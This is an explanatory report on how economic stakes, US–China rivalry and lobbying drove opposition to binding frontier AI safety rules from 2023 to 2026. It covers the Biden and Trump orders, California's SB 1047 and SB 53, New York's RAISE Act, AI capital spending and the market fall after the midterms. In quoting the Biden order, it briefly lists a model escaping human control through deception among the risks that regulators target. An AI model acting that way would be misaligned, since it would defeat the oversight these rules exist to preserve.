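# Economic and strategic stakes as drivers of opposition to AI safety regulation

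## What counts as AI safety regulation, and how did opposition to it grow?

AI safety regulation means binding rules to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Such rules can require a developer to test a model, report on it, protect it from theft or withhold it from release. In 2023 the American government and the European Union were drafting such rules, and Britain convened an international summit on AI safety. Opposition grew from 2024, as companies, investors and officials organised against the rules. As they campaigned, governments delayed, vetoed or repealed some of the rules.

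Commentators usually attribute the backlash to the money invested in AI, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of a large public disaster. They disagree about how much each cause matters, and some put other causes first. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, ranked the influence of the second Trump administration above geopolitical competition and industry pressure, and also cited AI's growing record of success. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, stressed that voters gave AI safety low priority and that no series of escalating accidents was forcing politicians to act. Judging between these accounts requires knowing which rules each one is about, because different AI rules have different opponents.

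### Which rules count

The rules at issue apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a way to identify these models, and American presidents have tried two. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 identified them mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can calculate their training compute in advance, but because these tests are secret, they can only find out whether the 2026 order covers a model by asking the government.

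Many other AI laws fall outside the definition. Privacy rules limit what companies may do with personal data. Discrimination rules cover decisions such as hiring and lending, copyright rules govern whether developers may train on protected works, and newer laws cover chatbots that children use. A bank that screens loan applicants with a small model must comply with discrimination law, but a frontier safety law would not apply to it.

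Britain has separated AI security from bias and freedom of speech more clearly than the United States has. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, as Kraus reported. In the United States, some Republicans, as Kraus noted, suspect that talk of AI safety is a cover for progressive causes, so hostility to anti-discrimination rules can also reduce support for a rule on biological weapons. A count of votes on "AI regulation" therefore combines several disputes unless the bills are sorted by subject.

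The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that concern about extinction had often eclipsed harms that AI already causes. It also argued that this concern had tied governments more closely to the companies, since most safety work was voluntary and led by industry. Its complaint about priorities is open to dispute, but the reliance on voluntary work is a good reason to keep the word "binding" in the definition. In 2023 the White House asked sixteen AI companies for voluntary safety commitments. The essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that researchers who checked two years later found an average score of 52 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

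Much of the American fight has been over who may regulate. Under preemption, a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so preemption alone would remove the states' rules without replacing them. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan paired a three-year override with a federal framework (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

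Transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, are the mildest form of safety regulation. They require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to prove that a model is safe. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down.

### The Biden order and its repeal

The main federal attempt at binding rules was *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages and covers privacy, civil rights, workers and competition as well as safety. The duties on frontier developers take up part of section 4.2.

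That section rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden used it to make the Commerce Department collect reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards for users.

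Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. Running at that speed, a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model of reportable size.

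Section 4.2 imposed a light burden compared with later bills. It did not let officials block a release. A company with alarming test results had to hand them over but could then sell the model. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* adds that the threshold applied to no model before the order ended, although the text also covered plans to train one.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. He used the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. In a later order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, Trump said he had rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda that day. He gave reasons specific to AI on 23 January, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), where he called for American leadership and for systems free from "ideological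 bias".

The repeal is weak evidence for any of the three usual causes, because a president who was revoking his predecessor's orders in bulk might well have revoked this one regardless of the state of AI investment or Chinese research. The replacement order is somewhat better evidence. Its language about leadership fits the rivalry explanation, but its concern about ideological bias reflects a partisan dispute that none of the three causes covers.

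### From the Senate hearings to the 2026 midterms

The main events, most of them American, ran as follows.

- May 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified in the Senate that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, by the AI Now Institute's account, Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision.
- 30 October 2023. Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
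- November 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Leicht credits the summit with the commitments that followed there and at Seoul in 2024, and with an international scientific report.
- 29 September 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 after most of the industry had opposed it.
- 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the Biden order.
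- February 2025. At the Paris summit, now called the AI Action Summit, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.
- Mid-2025. Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws. The Senate took the restrictions out of the "Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's tax and spending package, according to Taft's *Executive Order 14148*, a law firm's guide.
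- 29 September 2025. Newsom signed SB 53. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul cut the RAISE Act, which had begun with mandatory safety duties, down to something close to the Californian text.
- 11 December 2025. Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to use broadband funds as leverage.
- May and June 2026. Trump called off the signing of an order on early government access to frontier models, then signed what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described as a nearly identical text. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.
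- 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress. On the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported.

The retreat was never complete. California and New York passed laws during the backlash, though weaker ones than their legislatures had first approved, and the White House turned its attention back to frontier models in 2026 after dropping Biden's reporting requirements. The elections have made the next step hard to predict. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, does not think AI decided many votes outside local contests, but expects Congress to pass a law with mandatory testing early in 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, describes any such bill as unlikely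 to become law while Trump is president, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Three causes as testable claims

If money explains the backlash, opposition should be strongest among companies whose revenue and investment depend most on quick releases. These companies should also resist a duty to delay a release or pass an outside audit more than a duty to publish a document. The drafting of the 2026 order offers a small example. The version that Trump rejected in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order has 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This bargaining over the length of a delay fits the claim that cost matters. Equal hostility to light and burdensome rules would count against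 the money explanation, as would firm resistance from politicians who have no AI industry at home and take none of its money.

The rivalry explanation depends on the China argument, which is that safety rules would slow American developers and let China take the lead in AI. If governments act on this fear, opposition should rise when China appears to be catching up. China appeared to be catching up in January 2025, when R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, set off record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Opposition should be weak where nobody feels they are in a race, such as in countries with no frontier developer to protect, or on issues with little bearing on who leads, such as children's chatbots. People who sincerely fear losing to China should also favour rules that guard model weights against theft, which would help the United States stay ahead, even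 as they oppose other rules. Someone who cites China against every rule probably has another motive as well.

The lack of a large AI disaster cannot explain the backlash on its own, because there had been none in 2023, when governments promised rules, or in 2025, when they backed away. Perhaps the warnings of 2023 lost force as capable models kept coming out and nothing dreadful followed. Or perhaps the financial stakes and rivalry grew, and there was no frightened public to push back. In either case, visible harm should revive support for rules.

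Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Leicht cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which political support for nuclear power fell sharply, and warns that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said in the AsiaOne story that a crisis could build enough support for AI rules to overcome the president's opposition.

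The events of 2026 complicate the prediction. In April Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and OpenAI announced a cyber model of its own. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* credits these two models with reshaping the administration's approach. Neither event was a disaster. If a demonstration of danger is enough to bring governments back to the subject, the prediction should cover visible danger in general, and a test that looked only for deaths or damage would miss part of the effect.

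### Why dates alone cannot separate the causes

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off several of these changes. Kraus recounts that within months Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, American searches for "AI race" were rising, and a prominent public letter was calling for a pause in training stronger models. Investment and rivalry both kept growing after that, and vetoes and repeals increased over the same period.

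Economic and strategic motives can be just as hard to separate in a single decision. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that Trump called off the May 2026 signing after talking to Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that build AI models. He told reporters the reason was America's lead over China. Either motive would be enough to explain the decision, and its timing cannot show which one caused it.

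Comparing cases helps when some causes stay roughly constant while another varies. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. In that year, investment grew and DeepSeek made the Chinese challenge more visible, so both money and rivalry gave him more reason to veto the second bill than the first. But SB 53 was less costly, and its signing fits the money claim's prediction that cheaper rules meet less opposition. One pair of bills cannot settle the matter, particularly because Trump had meanwhile repealed the federal order, giving states more reason to act.

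Companies in the same country face the same competition from China and the same record of AI accidents, so neither can explain why they disagree about regulation. OpenAI supported the order that Trump shelved in May 2026. Anthropic gave SB 1047 late, qualified support, while large parts of the industry fought it. Commercial position may explain such splits, but so may the convictions of company leaders. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure a company's commercial exposure separately from its conduct.

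France proposed bringing general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, but about eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company. Kraus points out that Trump's election in 2024 cannot explain France's reversal, which came earlier. The reversal fits well with the claim that financial stakes drive opposition, though the three governments also wrote of a "global race of AI", which shows some sense of rivalry.

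Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that investment and rivalry alone do not set the level of opposition. Both kept growing through those years, yet the administration that had repealed Biden's reporting duties asked for early access to frontier models, and most American voters in a Reuters poll published in October 2026 wanted new rules for AI. AI's new hacking abilities are one possible reason. Another is the price of electricity near data centres. If that is what changed voters' minds, the shift is weak evidence on whether visible danger revives support for safety rules.

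## How much money would safety rules put at risk?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods between July and September 2026. In all of 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, those four companies and Oracle spent $162 billion, according to a count on Voronoi, a data graphics site. Spending on this scale gives companies a reason to fight anything that might slow their returns. But a safety rule threatens only a small part of the money, and the size of that part depends on what the rule requires.

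### Money spent and money promised

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that capital spending by the five companies quadrupled after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Their spending came to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Voronoi's total for the last quarter of 2025 was $141 billion, so a fourfold rise implies roughly $35 billion a quarter in early 2023. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts spending by the four companies other than Oracle at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025.

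Figures for 2026 combine actual and planned spending. By Fitzgerald's calculation, the four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and they expected to reach $720 billion to $740 billion by the end of the year. In February their forecasts totaled about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a higher figure, $828 billion, because it includes SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, and uses the top of each company's range.

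Contracts for later years are larger still. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and the total includes items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences. Alphabet's share alone passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Morgan Stanley reached a similar total of about $3 trillion for a different group of seven companies, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

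A company generally still owes the money it has promised if a safety rule postpones sales of its models. The companies also have less spare cash to cover a delay than they used to. Epoch AI estimates that their capital spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while their cash from operations has grown by 23 per cent a year. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count except Microsoft spent more on capital goods than their operations brought in. Companies in that position have to borrow or raise money, and lenders dislike delays in sales.

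Private investment in AI companies is smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the American total at $67 billion in 2023 and $109 billion in 2024, close to the $110 billion cited by the London think tank Chatham House. Revenue at the leading developers has grown much faster. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023 and over $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said its revenue grew from about $100 million to between $9 billion and $10 billion over the same two years.

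People who don't own AI companies also have money at stake. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution because it includes ordinary computers and software and does not subtract imported equipment. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related shares had produced 75 per cent of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release. Politicians who have never taken money from an AI company may still worry that a safety rule could hurt growth or pension funds.

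### Why a few companies out-organise a large public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a small one. When lobbying succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. A member therefore has reason to pay for a whole campaign only when its own share of the gain is greater than the cost, or s × V > c, where V is the benefit to the group, s is the fraction the member receives and c is the cost of the campaign.

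Suppose five developers would save a total of $2 billion by defeating a rule, and a campaign against it costs $50 million. A developer with a fifth of the savings would gain $400 million, so it could pay for the entire campaign and still be $350 million better off. Now suppose the rule would spare 330 million Americans an expected $10 billion of harm, or about $30 each. The public has five times as much at stake as the companies, but hardly anyone would spend a day studying the bill for $30.

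Olson's theory predicts which groups will organise, but not which will win. Large groups can still organise if they offer members something extra or if a rich donor pays, as some donors do for AI safety groups. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed that laws with costs concentrated on a few and benefits spread across many do pass when a politician or campaigner rouses the public, often after a scandal.

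The theory also helps explain why data centres met stronger local resistance in 2026 than frontier models did. A data centre can bring noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills to one county, so its neighbours have a concentrated stake of their own. Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that the 41 ballot measures on data centres were spread over ten states. No county has a comparable reason to campaign for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

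Even after a law passes, regulators have far less money than the companies they oversee. Chatham House compares the hundreds of billions that companies invest with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators with so little money have to rely on what developers choose to show them.

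### What each kind of rule costs

Publishing a safety plan takes engineers' and lawyers' time. A developer that already has a plan for its own use pays little more to publish it, although it may then face embarrassment or legal action for breaking it. An outside audit adds fees, and the developer has to show the auditor test results and technical details it would rather keep secret. If the law forbids release until the audit is finished, the developer also loses whatever the model would have earned in the meantime. Liability for harm is the hardest cost to budget for, because it may never arise or may exceed everything the company owns.

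The best-known estimates of compliance costs are European and concern ordinary AI products. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check that the system complied. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the Center had misused their figure of a 17 per cent extra cost by applying it to AI spending in general. They had calculated it for high-risk systems made by companies with no safeguards in place.

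Neither side's percentages apply directly to frontier models, because writing a safety plan for a model that cost a billion dollars to train does not take thousands of times as long as writing one for a €170,000 product. Fixed costs like this burden small developers most, which is a reason for frontier laws to exempt them.

Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and a new model would add 10 per cent, or $5 billion a year, from the day of release. If a rule delays the release by 30 days and the company never recovers the lost sales, it loses $5 billion × 30/365, or about $0.41 billion. The table compares this loss with those from the other kinds of rule, using assumptions chosen only for illustration.

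| Rule | Assumption | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Ten staff at $500,000 each | $5 million a year |
| Outside audit | $20 million in fees and staff time, no delay | $20 million a year |
| Delay before release | 30 days, as above | $411 million per model |
| Liability for harm | One chance in 1,000 each year of causing $100 billion in damage | $100 million a year on average, but $100 billion if the harm occurs |

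California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The company in the example earns that much in about ten and a half minutes, and one 30-day delay would cost it as much as 411 maximum penalties. A fine this small gives a large developer little financial reason either to comply with the law or to fight it.

The delay could cost less than $0.41 billion. That figure is revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller because serving customers costs money. Some customers would wait and buy later, and a developer could run the required tests while it prepared the launch. But a rival that faced no delay might win customers and keep them. Models also age quickly, and if the company replaces each one after six months, a 30-day delay removes about a sixth of the extra income from it.

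The same arithmetic may explain why officials and companies bargained over the 2026 executive order. If each day of government access had postponed sales, the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have cost the example company $0.19 billion per model, and the 90 days in the rejected draft would have cost it $1.23 billion. The larger sum is about 2.5 per cent of the company's yearly revenue, so it would have had reason to lobby against the delay but could have survived it.

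Developers resisted SB 53 much less than SB 1047, the costlier of California's two bills. Direct cost cannot fully explain their opposition, however. Chatham House lists transparency requirements among the rules that companies have commercial reasons to resist, because competition rewards secrecy. Parts of the industry also fund super PACs (political committees with no spending limits) and press for federal preemption of state laws that would cost a large developer very little.

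A company may oppose a law that would cost it little because it fears a more expensive one will follow, or because it doesn't want to comply with fifty different state versions. Both motives are financial, but they make it harder to test the claim that money drives opposition, since fear of later rules could explain resistance to any rule. The claim is most convincing when companies accept one duty in a bill and reject another, because the cost differs while most other things stay the same.

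### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

Share prices are another guide to what investors think regulation would cost. On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 per cent. The Nasdaq 100, which covers its largest companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) treats the fall as a response to the new Congress, which will help decide how AI is regulated and how much computing power companies can build.

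The fall is far too large to reflect the direct cost of safety rules. Suppose ten developers as big as the company in the example each had to delay four models a year by 30 days for ten years. The total cost would be about $164 billion, or less than 7 per cent of what the Nasdaq 100 lost in a day.

Analysts quoted in the Straits Times talked mainly about data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the capacity that American data centres were due to add in 2028. Texas had just elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a temporary moratorium on new data centres. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* reports that Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI have made large investments in the state. Investors evidently feared a moratorium, which is a form of regulation but does not require anyone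 to test a model.

The pattern of losses also suggests that investors did not mainly fear mandatory testing or delayed releases. Nvidia fell 9 per cent and its fellow chipmaker AMD 17 per cent, while companies that run data centres, such as Applied Digital and IREN, lost more than 14 per cent. Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google builds frontier models, fell only 2.2 per cent, half as much as the S&P 500, and should have done worse if testing or delays had been the main fear. SpaceX, which also develops models, did fall 9 per cent, but investors may have been worried about its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic would have provided a better test, but neither was publicly traded.

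Several other things were pushing prices down at the time.

- Doubts about returns on AI spending had been growing before the vote. The Nasdaq 100 lost over $1 trillion on 30 October, partly because of the companies' spending plans, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.
- Interest rates had risen in late summer, which made borrowing harder for CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out computing power for AI.
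- Intel and Qualcomm, both chipmakers, had given investors disappointing news about their sales.
- Asian markets fell sharply overnight before the American fall. South Korea's main index lost 5.28 per cent, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

The timing also doesn't fit a simple political explanation well. On 4 November, after investors had learned of the Democratic sweep, the Dow Jones had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Shares in data-centre suppliers fell that day, but Amazon, Meta and Google rose. KSL's story attributes their gains to hopes that limits on construction would leave the companies with more cash. So investors first treated the restrictions as good news for the biggest spenders, then changed their minds a day later. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, saw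 the week's swings more as a knee-jerk reaction than as a guide to how shares would fare under a Democratic Congress.

Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* that the S&P 500 had nearly recovered its losses by 11 November, led by AI companies. The Nasdaq then fell again and ended the month down 3.8 per cent, even after a late rise of more than 8 per cent, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). The election result did not change during those weeks, so it cannot account for all of these movements. The episode is reasonable evidence that investors priced in limits on construction, but weak evidence that they priced in much for safety rules.

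### Could clear rules attract investment?

The argument so far has treated regulation only as a cost, which Abiri (2025) disputes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as part of a wider case against deregulation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that uncertain liability paralyses companies, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Clear rules let investors plan for what the law will require, instead of having to allow for the worst version of an unknown law they expect after the next election.

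Much of the research behind this view concerns environmental rules. Abiri cites a 1995 article by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that well-designed environmental regulation can prompt innovations that repay part or all of its cost. He also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Small effects are evidence against predictions of ruin, but they do not show that regulation attracts money. An AI developer may also have only months to recover its costs before a rival matches its model, whereas a carmaker has years to recover the cost of a cleaner engine.

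Spending since California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 is at least consistent with the modest version of Abiri's claim. The four largest spenders raised their capital budgets by over 70 per cent in the following year, so a transparency law in the industry's home state did not deter them. This doesn't show whether the law attracted any of the money, and it is weak evidence about the effect of stricter rules. Chatham House sees a stronger effect in the opposite direction, with governments softening their rules to win investment.

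Companies can also want certainty without wanting strict rules. A federal law that replaced fifty state laws with a short list of reporting duties would give them certainty, and so would a law that required an audit and a 90-day wait before every release. Only the second would cost the company in the example over a billion dollars per model.

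## How do AI companies and investors fight safety rules, and how often do they win?

Since 2023, American AI companies and their investors have tried to change the text of safety rules they expect to cost them money, persuade the officials who will decide on those rules, and help defeat the politicians who propose them. They have weakened bills more often than stopped them. Campaign spending, their most visible method, had produced little by the end of 2026.

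### Lobbying, hiring and access

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is a detailed early account of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that causes an outcome harmful to the public interest. Lobbying for a good law therefore doesn't count as capture, and neither does a failed attempt to pass a bad one.

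In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 anonymous interviews, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees chose from a list the methods of influence they thought mattered most in AI policy.

| Method | Example | Interviews, out of 17 |
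|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Telling officials that safety and innovation conflict | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Paying for research centres | 10 |
| Controlling information | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Encouraging officials to defer to well-known engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Shaping press coverage of AI | 7 |
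| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, invitations to speak | 4 |

These numbers show which methods experts noticed, and experts can notice a method that hasn't changed any law. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older theory of capture, in which large companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep out smaller rivals.

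The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. An association can make one position look like the consensus of a whole industry, and it lets a member company oppose a bill without signing a letter itself. Many companies also supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private, so public statements are an unreliable guide to what companies want.

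Companies also hire people who know how Congress works. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Interviewees disagreed about how much such hires mattered in early 2024, though some expected more of them once there were rules to interpret. People also move from industry into government. In December 2024 Trump chose as AI advisers the technology investor David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had until recently been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their appointments gave investors a voice in the White House, but Trump already disliked regulation and would probably have looked for similar advisers anyway.

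Some executives can call the president directly. Zuckerberg and Musk did so before Trump shelved the May 2026 federal order, though he signed a weaker version within weeks.

In a larger 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles for signs of corporate influence and counted 249 instances. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles covered large international AI events, and the researchers sorted what they found into 27 patterns. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. News coverage favours what companies do in public, so this method probably misses private meetings, and an instance of influence in an article doesn't prove that a law changed. Fights over particular bills offer better evidence, because successive drafts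 show what the opponents gained.

### The campaign against SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and made cloud computing companies check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

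For a first offence, the maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later offences, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. The state could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop.

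Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, more than 130 start-up founders and many developers of open-source software, which anyone can download and adapt. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed it. Supporters included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk endorsed it too, though his company xAI would have had to obey it.

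Many of the objections were about money. In May 2024 ten trade associations, including the Software and Information Industry Association, sent the state senate a joint letter warning of high compliance costs and fines that could reach many millions of dollars (SIIA, 2024). They predicted that investment and future tax revenue would move to other technology centres. Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The founders wrote that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech".

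Wiener's supporters answered that hardly any start-up trains a model costing $100 million. The opponents had a better argument about indirect costs, which the news site CalMatters reported during the campaign. Many start-ups build on free models such as Meta's Llama, and Meta argued that developers would release fewer of these if they could be held responsible for how other people used them. A company that offers its model only through its own website can monitor users and cut them off, but a company that has published its model weights cannot. The bill's shutdown and liability provisions therefore threatened Meta's business model more than OpenAI's.

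Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the companies feared liability most, because they were not used to it. That is plausible, since liability is the hardest of these costs to budget for.

Other predictions were weaker. The founders' letter claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse, but the bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener recalled that technology companies had threatened to leave California over its 2018 privacy law and then stayed. The trade associations had some objections that were not about money, including the vagueness of terms such as "hazardous capability". They also wanted the federal government to set the rules, and pointed to Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked eight months later, as the better approach.

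The campaign changed the bill before it reached the governor. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if lawmakers made several amendments, including the removal of a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Lawmakers dropped the agency and the perjury provision in August. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. The state senate had passed the first version by 32 votes to 1 in May, but it passed the milder final version by only 29 to 9. Lobbying is a likely reason opposition grew, since the bill had become easier for companies to accept.

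Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, writing that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. The bill's supporters suspected that he had listened to his donors. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that collected anonymous accounts from the bill's campaigners, names the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The blog concedes that Conway's AI holdings were no larger than those of many other investors. Newsom had also warned a conference about overregulation in May, months before the bill reached him. He may have come to that view on his own or heard it earlier from donors.

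### How opponents cut down SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The law holds each company to its own promises rather than to a set level of safety, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

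The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes lawmakers had made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped outside audits, which would have begun in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors, whom companies often hire to test their models, lost whistleblower protection. If someone copied a frontier model by stealing its weights, the developer would have to tell the state only if the theft had led to death or injury.

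The list is firmer evidence of industry influence than anything known about Newsom's veto, because a legislative committee recorded both the changes and the reason for them. The theory about Conway depends on guesses about what Newsom was thinking.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December after securing an agreement to cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. She kept a short deadline for reporting incidents.

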